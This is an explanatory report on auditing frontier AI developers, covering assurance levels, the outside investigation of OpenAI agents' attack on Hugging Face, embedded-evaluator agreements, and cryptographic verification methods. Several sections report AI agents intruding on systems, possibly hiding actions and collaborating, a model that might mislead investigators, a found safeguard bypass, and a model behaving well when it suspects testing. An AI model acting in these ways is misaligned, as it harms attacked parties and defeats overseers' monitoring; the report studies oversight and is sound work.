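Suppose a developer claims its filters block 99% of requests for help building a weapon. If its own staff test the filters and report the figure, that is a self-assessment. In an evaluation, someone measures a property of the system, for example by sending 10,000 such requests and counting how many get through.

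An audit is an independent check of a company's claims or conduct against a standard, using non-public information. An auditor would ask whether the 99% figure is true, whether customers get the same filters that the testers saw, and whether managers followed the company's own rules when they approved the release. In a government inspection, officials have legal powers to ask such questions, so the company cannot simply decline.

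This report distinguishes evaluations from audits as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) does. The paper proposes a system of private auditors for the most advanced developers. Several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to benefit from demand for such work.

A government body can also carry out an ordinary evaluation. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a general way round the model's safeguards against cyber misuse in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI was not obliged to wait for the institute's verdict or to act on it.

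### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an audit's conclusions depend on trusting the company. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular AI systems, and the highest is continuous verification. Higher levels take longer and cost more because the auditor checks more claims directly.

| Level | What the auditor examines | Confidence in the result | Status |
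|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly particular AI systems | Depends heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the whole company | Depends less on the company's statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | A wider range of systems and decisions, with fewer assumptions | Higher than AAL-2, but short of ruling out deception | Not yet feasible |
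| AAL-4 | The full range of relevant systems, decisions and risks | The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A developer might claim, for instance, that none of its internal models can switch off the software that monitors them. At AAL-1, an auditor might test one model and otherwise rely on the developer's description of the monitoring. At AAL-2, the auditor might also interview engineers and read records of what each model can reach. But the developer could have altered those records or left a model out of them. To rule that out, an auditor would need a way to check the records against the machines across the whole company.

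An audit can also go out of date within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues propose attaching conditions to each finding and withdrawing the finding automatically when those conditions no longer hold.

One argument for outside auditors bears directly on systemic risk, because an auditor who works for several developers can notice a flaw they share, which none of them could discover by examining only itself. METR did some work of this kind in February and March 2026, when several developers gave it access to their most capable internal models. It wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. The companies approved which non-public information could appear in the public version, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

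### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let three outside researchers investigate on its premises. Two worked for METR, and the third, from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, joined METR's team as a contractor. The terms appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which OpenAI allowed the researchers to publish after making redactions.

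On 29 July the researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the design of the original test contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question.

Under the agreement, the investigation did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned repairs were adequate. The agreement also ended the period under investigation on 13 July, although agents kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after that.

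A regulator concerned with systemic risk would probably have started with the questions the agreement excluded. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November and described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has yet tested that claim, but if it is right, the researchers studied one incident closely under an agreement that kept them from asking about the others.

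The researchers originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They started with about 285 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, the company invited them back on 5 and 6 August. They still noted in their second draft that the transcripts were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back again on 15 and 16 August. They received a fuller set of 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the first, only then. The final report drew on about 1,300 transcripts, so the earlier drafts had relied on roughly a fifth of that total.

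The researchers checked whether the fuller set was complete by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. The test was not fully independent, because OpenAI had also supplied the messages, but it shows how an examiner can check a company's records against each other.

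They could not question the main model involved in the attack, which OpenAI said it had also locked away from its own researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems directly either, but they could request more data, and they spoke in some depth with nine of the company's researchers.

The three researchers could not have read all the evidence in six days. Many transcripts were several million tokens long, and reading even two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, would take one person 100 hours at 250 words a minute. The researchers therefore had AI agents do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The agents made errors that took time to catch. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them.

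OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The researchers' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the researchers paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. The researchers say in the published report that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from the redactions they point out.

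The researchers changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They also acknowledged that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents had affected their judgement while drafting. They stood by their substantive findings, and there is no obvious reason to doubt them on this, since the report describes serious misconduct by OpenAI's agents in detail. But a reader cannot tell how the report would differ if its writers had not needed to be invited back.

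During the same weeks, METR and Redwood also tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and accepted stricter terms. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI could redact sensitive information and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. A regulator reading the summary would not have known whether anything was missing.

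### Promises of editorial independence

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work temporarily inside a developer with access to its staff and systems. On 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access". Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence" for them.

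Reuters reported in October, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies reportedly feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They were still seeking strict control on 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

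Even a company that only redacts secrets, with no say over the rest of a report, can weaken it if a secret is also the evidence of danger, as the charging rate was for the hypothetical battery maker. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that such overlaps lead to arguments with AI companies too.

The negotiators also discussed having employees watch embedded evaluators at work, and preventing an evaluator from working at two companies at once. Banning simultaneous work would protect trade secrets but make it harder for an evaluator to notice a flaw that two developers share.

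Evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter in September. They asked for independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies, and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

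Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job", as quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing OpenAI's intellectual property and called the stated reasons a pretext, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

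OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had clearly violated its policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what they had described in their public letter. It denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns and said it remained committed to embedded assessors. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement, which does not describe the violations.

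There is too little public evidence to determine why OpenAI dismissed the three employees. Whichever side is right, the dispute could lead cautious engineers to tell outside evaluators less, because they know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a disagreement over sensitive information but do not know exactly what those colleagues did. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Balesni said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to speak.

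### The November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. METR and Apollo Research test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, Transluce builds methods for examining AI systems, and Goodfire studies models' internal workings. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post by thezvi, contains many of the published terms and quotes the announcements at length.

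| Assessor | What it will examine | Announced terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour | METR sets its own priorities within that run, and a second assessment depends on further agreement |
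| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour | Six weeks, perhaps followed by eight more in early 2027, with no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, but Goodfire will also publish findings |

These arrangements give outsiders access to much that a public model does not, including unreleased models, training data and monitoring records. But critics pointed out that outsiders still have far less access than employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Korbak called Altman's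 September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was walking back.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees it had not approved in advance, and could ask it to confirm things they had learned informally.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that somebody switched off a monitoring system for a week. Under its terms, Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. These terms are clearly better than those of the summer's monitoring test,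 but if the claim is unconfirmed, readers would still have to guess what the engineer said.

Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can approve the members of many of the teams and can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, technical difficulty or intellectual property. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

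The agreements also have a gap that more access would not fill. As thezvi observes, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The assessments are therefore closer to specialised evaluations than to an audit of the company. Assessors may see more non-public information than AAL-1 requires, but the assessments do not cover the company-wide risks that an AAL-2 audit must cover.

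### Who chooses, pays, publishes and ends the work

Financial auditors have faced the same conflicts for much longer. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) uses Andersen as its main example of the danger of letting auditors depend financially on the companies they audit.

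Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which changed who chooses a listed company's auditor and limited what other services the auditor may sell it, but the company still pays the auditor.

| | Enron's audit before 2002 | US listed companies since 2002 | The Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the examiner? | Enron, with its managers heavily involved | A committee of independent directors | OpenAI |
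| Who pays? | Enron, which also bought consulting | The company, but its auditor may not sell it most kinds of consulting | METR took no fee, though OpenAI supplied computing credits |
| Who controls the findings? | Andersen wrote an opinion, which Enron had to publish with its accounts | The auditor writes the opinion, and the company must publish it | METR wrote the report, and OpenAI could redact non-public information |
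| Who may end the work? | Enron or Andersen, with public notice of a change | The directors' committee or the auditor, with public notice of a change | OpenAI, which controlled access to its premises, or the researchers |

METR was more financially independent of the companies it assessed than a modern financial auditor is. It does not take payment from developers for such assessments, and it says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it still needs the companies' permission to see anything important. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

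Other examiners may depend on developers in different ways, and Koivula and Tlaie mention owning shares in an AI company and the prospect of a job there. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before the two signed their agreement, according to a report in The Information that thezvi cites. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, but a company has less reason to embarrass a developer that might buy it.

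The best evidence that it matters who chooses and pays an auditor comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire and pay their own environmental auditors, who often reported falsely that plants met the limits. In an experiment published in 2013, Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment tested several reforms together, so it does not show which mattered most. Pollution readings are also much easier to recheck than judgements about whether an AI model is deceptive.

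An examiner that can refuse to give an opinion has some power. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The model had often remarked that it might be in a test, so Apollo did not think its good behaviour was strong evidence without much more work. Anthropic could still release the model, whereas a company listed on an American exchange cannot normally file its annual accounts without an auditor's opinion.

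Governments can also stop an examination. The Trump administration had blocked American companies from giving the UK's AI Security Institute early access to their models, and lifted the block on 11 October, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

Sarbanes-Oxley also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors and can bar them from the work. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, along with limits on how soon people can move between auditors and developers. The board has not made audits reliable, but it does record their failures. Its inspectors found serious deficiencies in about 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, although they deliberately include many risky ones. Nobody keeps such a record for AI evaluators.

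### The White House accord and legal mandates

On 29 September President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and behaviour and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding". It has no formal enforcement mechanism and does not specify how the reviews should work, so each company can decide who chooses the examiner and who may publish.

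The accord produced results quickly. OpenAI cited it seven weeks later when announcing the four agreements, and a legislature would have struggled to write and pass an audit law in that time. But a company that let its agreements lapse would break no law, and the accord gives regulators no enforceable right to the audit findings.

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made developers of the largest models hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. SB 53, which replaced it, does not require developers to use outside evaluators.

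American lawmakers have since returned to the idea. Fortune (2026) published an argument for the FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law that would have outside experts judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. This test would be tougher than SB 53's, which a developer can pass by following a weak framework. Most experts now work for the developers, and supporters also hope the bill would create a market for independent ones.

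States are also considering audits, with SB 315 in Illinois and a registry of auditors in California. A registry can keep out unqualified auditors, but if developers may pick anyone on the list, they can still look for the most lenient. If a mandate requires every developer to have an audit before there are enough competent auditors, the audits may become the checkbox exercise that Brundage and colleagues fear.

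Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice must use independent evaluators for their riskiest models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. The EU's Digital Services Act goes further for very large social networks and search engines, requiring an independent audit every year at the company's expense.

| Arrangement | Must the company accept an outside examiner? | What a regulator receives |
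|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | No, the pledge is voluntary | Nothing that it can insist on under the accord |
| OpenAI's agreements, November 2026 | Only as far as each contract requires | The published reports, after redaction |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | No | The company's account of how far outsiders took part |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Usually, if the company signs the safety chapter | Any available reports by the evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow |
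| EU Digital Services Act, audits since 2023 | Yes, every year | The full audit report, while the public may get a redacted one |

Under the contracts at OpenAI, withholding information from the public and withholding it from the regulator are a single decision. The Digital Services Act separates the two, so a company may keep a secret out of the public report while still giving it to the regulator. Brundage and colleagues likewise suggest that regulators should receive the unredacted report in some cases.

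The full reports would be especially useful for risks that several developers share. If two developers' models had the same flaw in their monitoring software, each developer might redact the software's name to keep attackers from exploiting the flaw. A regulator that held both full reports could connect the two findings, but readers of the public reports could not, and neither could evaluators whose contracts barred them from working at both companies.

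## Measuring a risk without revealing the secret

A regulator that collects full audit reports from several AI developers must also guard all their secrets. Cryptographers have developed ways to calculate some facts about a group without anyone collecting its members' secrets. These methods would suit a regulator that cares more about a total, such as the five trading firms' combined 40% of the market, than about each firm's position.

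Abbe and colleagues proposed such a method for finance. They explain that financial firms came to rely on trade secrecy because the US patent office long treated most of the firms' methods as unpatentable business processes.

### Adding up secret numbers

Secure multi-party computation is a cryptographic method that lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. The simplest version computes a sum.

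Suppose three firms have exposures of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, on a scale where no firm can exceed 1. Each firm privately sends a random number between 0 and 3 to each of the other two. It then adds the numbers it received to its own exposure, subtracts the numbers it sent, and publishes the result.

| | Exposure | Sends | Receives | Publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 0.1 | 1.4 to firm 2, 2.1 to firm 3 | 1.1 and 0.3 | 1.0 |
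| Firm 2 | 0.2 | 1.1 to firm 1, 2.3 to firm 3 | 1.4 and 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Firm 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 to firm 1, 2.9 to firm 2 | 2.1 and 2.3 | 1.5 |

Firm 1 calculates 0.1 + 1.1 + 0.3 − 1.4 − 2.1 = −2. The firms count modulo 3, so numbers wrap round at 3 as the hours on a clock do at 12, and −2 becomes 1. The three published numbers add up to 3.6, which wraps round to 0.6. This is the true total, because one firm added each random number and another subtracted it.

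Firm 1 might try to work out what firm 2 holds. It can remove the two random numbers it exchanged with firm 2 from firm 2's published 1.1, which leaves 0.8. But that 0.8 still includes the random numbers that firms 2 and 3 exchanged, which firm 1 never saw. Firm 1 can't tell, for example, whether firm 2 holds 0.2 and gained 0.6 from that exchange, or holds 0.5 and gained 0.3. It learns only that the other two firms hold 0.5 together, which it could find anyway by subtracting its own 0.1 from the total.

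This holds only if the firms follow the protocol and do not collude. If firms 1 and 3 shared their figures, they could subtract their combined 0.4 from the total and learn that firm 2 holds 0.2. No protocol that reveals the total could prevent this. With five firms, two colluders would learn only the other three firms' combined holding.

Running the protocol twice gives a Herfindahl index, a standard measure of concentration. The first run gives the total, which each firm uses to calculate its own share, and each firm then squares that share. The second run adds up the squares. Here the shares are one sixth, one third and one half, so the index is about 0.39. It would be 0.33 if the firms were equal and 1 if one firm held everything.

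With only three firms, however, the index reveals too much. Firm 1 can use it to calculate that the squares of the other two exposures add up to 0.13. Since the exposures themselves add up to 0.5, they must be 0.2 and 0.3, although firm 1 can't tell which firm has which. A regulator would need more participants or would have to publish less.

Abbe and colleagues tried the secure sum on the property loans of Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo from 1986 to 2010. The loan figures were already public, so anyone could confirm that the method gave the correct total. The researchers expect it to be very fast even with several thousand participants.

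### What can go wrong with a private total

If firm 3 enters 0.1 instead of 0.3, the total is 0.4 and nothing looks wrong. Abbe and colleagues accept that regulators would still need random inspections and penalties, but argue that firms would have little reason to lie once their secrets were safe. That is plausible for a firm that mainly fears its competitors, but one that fears the regulator still has a reason to lie, as Volkswagen did. It might also expect an honest total to bring stricter limits for everyone. A private sum also makes the lie harder to trace, since nobody sees the individual figures.

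The regulator must also ask for the right number. If it had privately added up the lenders' exposures to Long-Term Capital Management after subtracting collateral, the total would have been reassuringly small.

A total also doesn't show which firms are most exposed. Five firms could hold 40% between them with 8% each, or with 36% at one firm and 1% at each of the others. The Herfindahl index, calculated from each firm's share of that 40%, would distinguish these cases, at 0.20 and 0.81, without naming the large firm. A regulator that wanted that firm to reduce its position would still have to identify it.

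### Contagion between banks

A sum is too simple to measure some systemic risks, because the damage from a bank's failure depends on who owes money to whom. Suppose bank A has $1 billion in reserves and banks B, C, D and E have none. A owes B $1 billion, B owes C $1 billion, C owes D $1 billion, and D owes E $1 billion. E owes nothing. If A's reserves fall by 10%, A cannot pay B in full, so B cannot pay C in full, and every bank except E fails. But if each bank separately tests itself against a 10% fall in its own reserves, only A fails the test.

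Hastings, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2020), in *Privacy-Preserving Network Analytics*, use a chain like this to show why testing banks one at a time is not enough. They designed a private test of the whole network, and a version in *Management Science* followed in 2023. It works roughly as follows:

1. Each bank splits its reserves and debts into random pieces that add up to the true figures, and gives one piece to each participant. A single piece reveals nothing.
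2. Working only on the pieces, the participants assume that every bank pays its debts in full, and calculate which banks would run out of money.
3. They reduce those banks' payments and calculate whether any more banks would fail.
4. They repeat this as many times as there are banks.
5. They combine the pieces of the final result, and nothing else, for whoever is entitled to see it.

The private version of the program always runs for the maximum number of rounds. If it stopped as soon as no more banks failed, as an ordinary program would, everyone could infer from the running time how far the losses had spread.

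The result might be the number of failures, the total shortfall or the value of each bank. A regulator could learn which banks were in danger without seeing all their debts, if the banks agreed to that result or the law required it.

Hastings and colleagues tested the method on international lending data for 21 countries, treating each country as if it were one bank. They ran smaller versions on a single computer and estimated that all 21 countries would take about four minutes if the participants follow the protocol, and over 30 hours with software that also protects against participants who break it. Three participants could do the calculation for everyone in about 40% less time, but two of them could then collude to break the secrecy.

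Even 30 hours is quick compared with the 60 days hedge fund managers have to file Form PF. However, communication between participants grows with the square of their number, so the method would be hard to use with thousands of banks unless a few of them did the calculation for the rest.

The 30-hour version does not detect a bank that enters false figures at the start. The software could check that banks A and B report the same figure for A's debt to B, which would catch a lie by one of them. It would not catch a lie they had agreed on, or a false figure for A's reserves, which no other bank can confirm.

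### Use by public bodies

Hastings and colleagues recount how the city of Boston used secure multi-party computation to study pay differences between men and women at more than 150 companies. Many employers would have trusted a third party with their payroll data, but no institution wanted to be liable for a leak. *Deploying secure multi-party computation for financial data analysis* (Bogdanov, Talviste and Willemson, 2011) describes a system that a consortium of technology companies used to analyse its members' finances.

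Financial authorities seem to have got no further than research and trials. *DStress* (2017), which describes an earlier design, reports that the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research had begun to study private stress tests. CoinGeek quotes an executive of the software company involved as saying that the European Central Bank tried using the technique to match payments between banks. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, has a full specification and a small prototype of a system for combining confidential data, according to Cybernetica, which designed it. No regulator is widely known to use such a system routinely to measure systemic risk.

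Unfamiliarity is one likely reason. A project report for America's DataHub, a US data-sharing consortium, found that potential users considered the technique "too new", and one hospital preferred a different method because it had seen another study use it. A regulator that can demand the figures and keep them confidential may also have little need for a private total. The technique would be more useful where no single authority has power over all the participants, as with a group of banks in several countries.

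### Sealed tests of AI models

When an outside evaluator tests an AI model, the developer wants to protect the model's weights and the evaluator wants to keep its test questions secret. A developer that sees the questions might train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident.

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so even the machine's owner cannot read it. It also produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, called an attestation. The developer and the evaluator each check that the fingerprint matches software they have approved. They then send in the model and the questions over encrypted connections, and the enclave releases only the result they agreed on.

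The attestation proves that the approved software was running, but not that the developer supplied the same model its customers use or that the questions were good.

In 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, tried this with Anthropic. Beers and Toner (2025) report in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that the test took under two hours once everything was set up. But the model was GPT-2, an old public one, and the biology questions were public too, so neither side had a real secret to protect.

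In *Double Blind Evals*, published in November 2026, Trask, Messing and colleagues describe a pilot in which both sides had secrets. They put Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave with questions that no model had processed before, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The benchmark organisation MLCommons supplied the questions, and AVERI, a non-profit that assesses AI systems, encrypted them and judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own private questions.

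An enclave should keep data secret unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. In this pilot, however, Google was both the developer and the cloud provider, and its service signed and verified the attestation. The engineers also could not replace all of Google's proprietary code with open-source components, so AVERI had to accept some code that nobody had inspected on its behalf. AVERI therefore had to rely partly on trust that Google did not see the questions, although the method is supposed to make such trust unnecessary. Trask and colleagues, who include staff of Google and AVERI, acknowledge these weaknesses and plan to address them.

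The computing overhead is small. Trask and colleagues put it at under 5%, a figure they took from the chip maker NVIDIA rather than measuring it in the pilot. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, gives under 7% for a model with 8 billion weights and almost nothing for one with 70 billion. It adds that chip makers have kept the overhead low partly by giving up protection against physical attacks, so it still matters who has physical access to the machine. In the pilot, legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. The pilot used a single AI chip, whereas the largest models need many.

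An enclave also does not oblige a developer to take part. Beers and Toner note that in the projects they studied, the system's owner could refuse any question. In 2023, for instance, researchers found that Dailymotion's recommendations did not unduly favour suggestive videos. They never saw the company's data, but Dailymotion had approved the question and the code beforehand. Beers and Toner want laws requiring companies to accept important research they might prefer to decline.

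### Proofs about a hidden model

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and it does not require trust in a chip maker. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, designed one for auditing language models:

1. The auditor decides what to measure and which scores are acceptable.
2. The developer sends a commitment, a code calculated from the model's weights. The code does not reveal the weights, but the developer cannot later substitute different ones without the auditor noticing.
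3. Only then does the auditor choose the test questions.
4. The developer runs the model on the questions and returns the score with a proof.
5. The auditor checks the proof against the commitment.

The order matters because a developer that saw the questions first could adjust the model to pass. The protocol still does not stop a developer from training a model in advance to behave well whenever it seems to be in a test.

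The proof shows that the committed model got a particular score on particular questions. Liang and colleagues warn against reading it as a broader guarantee of safety. The auditor has to trust the mathematics and the software, but not the developer's computers. But unlike in an enclave, the developer sees the questions, so the auditor cannot safely use them again or include anything that must stay secret.

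A developer could also commit to a safe model and sell customers a different one. It could rule this out by attaching to each answer a proof that the committed model produced it. *NanoZK* (2026) describes such a system, but its proofs take minutes, which is too slow for live conversation. An auditor could instead demand proofs for a random sample of answers.

The cost depends heavily on what the developer has to prove:

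| What the proof covers | Model | Time to produce | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score on a test of 512 tokens | Language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | 41 to 59 seconds | Under half a second |
| The score on a test of 512 tokens | A language model with 13 billion weights | 131 seconds | Under half a second |
| One run of a model | Llama-2, with 7 billion weights | 388 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
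| One step of training | An image model with 10 million weights | 882 seconds | 0.13 seconds |
| Training with a privacy guarantee | A simple model with 41,000 weights | 100 hours | 100 hours, because the auditor takes part throughout |

The Llama-2 figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the rest come from Liang and colleagues. Liang and colleagues' own results, in the top two rows, are less reliable than they look because the researchers timed each operation separately on artificial numbers and added up the times, rather than timing a complete audit. The times also leave out the commitment, which takes two to four minutes for the smaller models but is done only once.

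*Towards Verifiable AI* also proposes a much faster method, but its proofs include some of the model's weights and internal activations, so it hides less. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) claims that its method can handle a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. All of these methods are research prototypes, and none of the results comes from a regulator's audit of a developer.

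Proving how a developer trained a model is much further from practical use. At 882 seconds a step, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years, even for an image model thousands of times smaller than today's large language models.

### Records of a training run

A less demanding option is to keep a signed record of the training. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what such a record could contain, including fingerprints of the training data, code, settings, chip type and finished model. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype platform that runs the training itself and signs the record, which anyone can check against the model.

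The signature proves that the record and the model have not changed since someone signed them, but the record's original accuracy depends on the signer. A developer that signs its own records could leave out a dataset. A regulator would have more reason to trust an independent platform, but the developer would then have to let that platform handle its model and data. Calculating and signing the fingerprints should take very little computation compared with training.

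A verifier could test whether a training record is true by repeating parts of the training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests choosing random pairs of consecutive snapshots of the model and checking that the declared data and code lead from one to the next. Suppose a run has 1,000 of these segments and the developer misdescribed 50 of them. A verifier that repeats 60 segments has about a 96% chance of picking at least one false one, using 6% of the computing needed for the original training. If only one segment is false, the chance falls to 6%. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes doing this in a data centre that both sides trust, because the verifier needs the real data and code. A dishonest developer might also write code that behaves in unexpected ways, and researchers have not ruled out every such trick.

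An accurate record of one training run also does not rule out others. *Mechanisms to Verify* suggests that data centre operators account for most of their chips' time. Suppose an operator's 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours in a month, and the operator shows that 70 million went to serving customers or training small models. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the remaining 2 million chip-hours could supply about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, far below California's threshold of 10²⁶. The regulator could then rule out a large training run there that month without learning what the company was working on. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes chips that would sign measurements of their own use, so the regulator would not have to take the operator's word. A company could still train a large model on chips that the regulator did not know about.

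Signed records might also help a regulator find a flaw that several developers share. Identical files have identical fingerprints, so a regulator with the fingerprints of every developer's training data could discover, without seeing the data, that three developers had used the same corrupted dataset. But changing a single character changes a file's fingerprint completely, so if each developer had cleaned its copy slightly differently, the regulator would need fingerprints of the individual documents to find the match.
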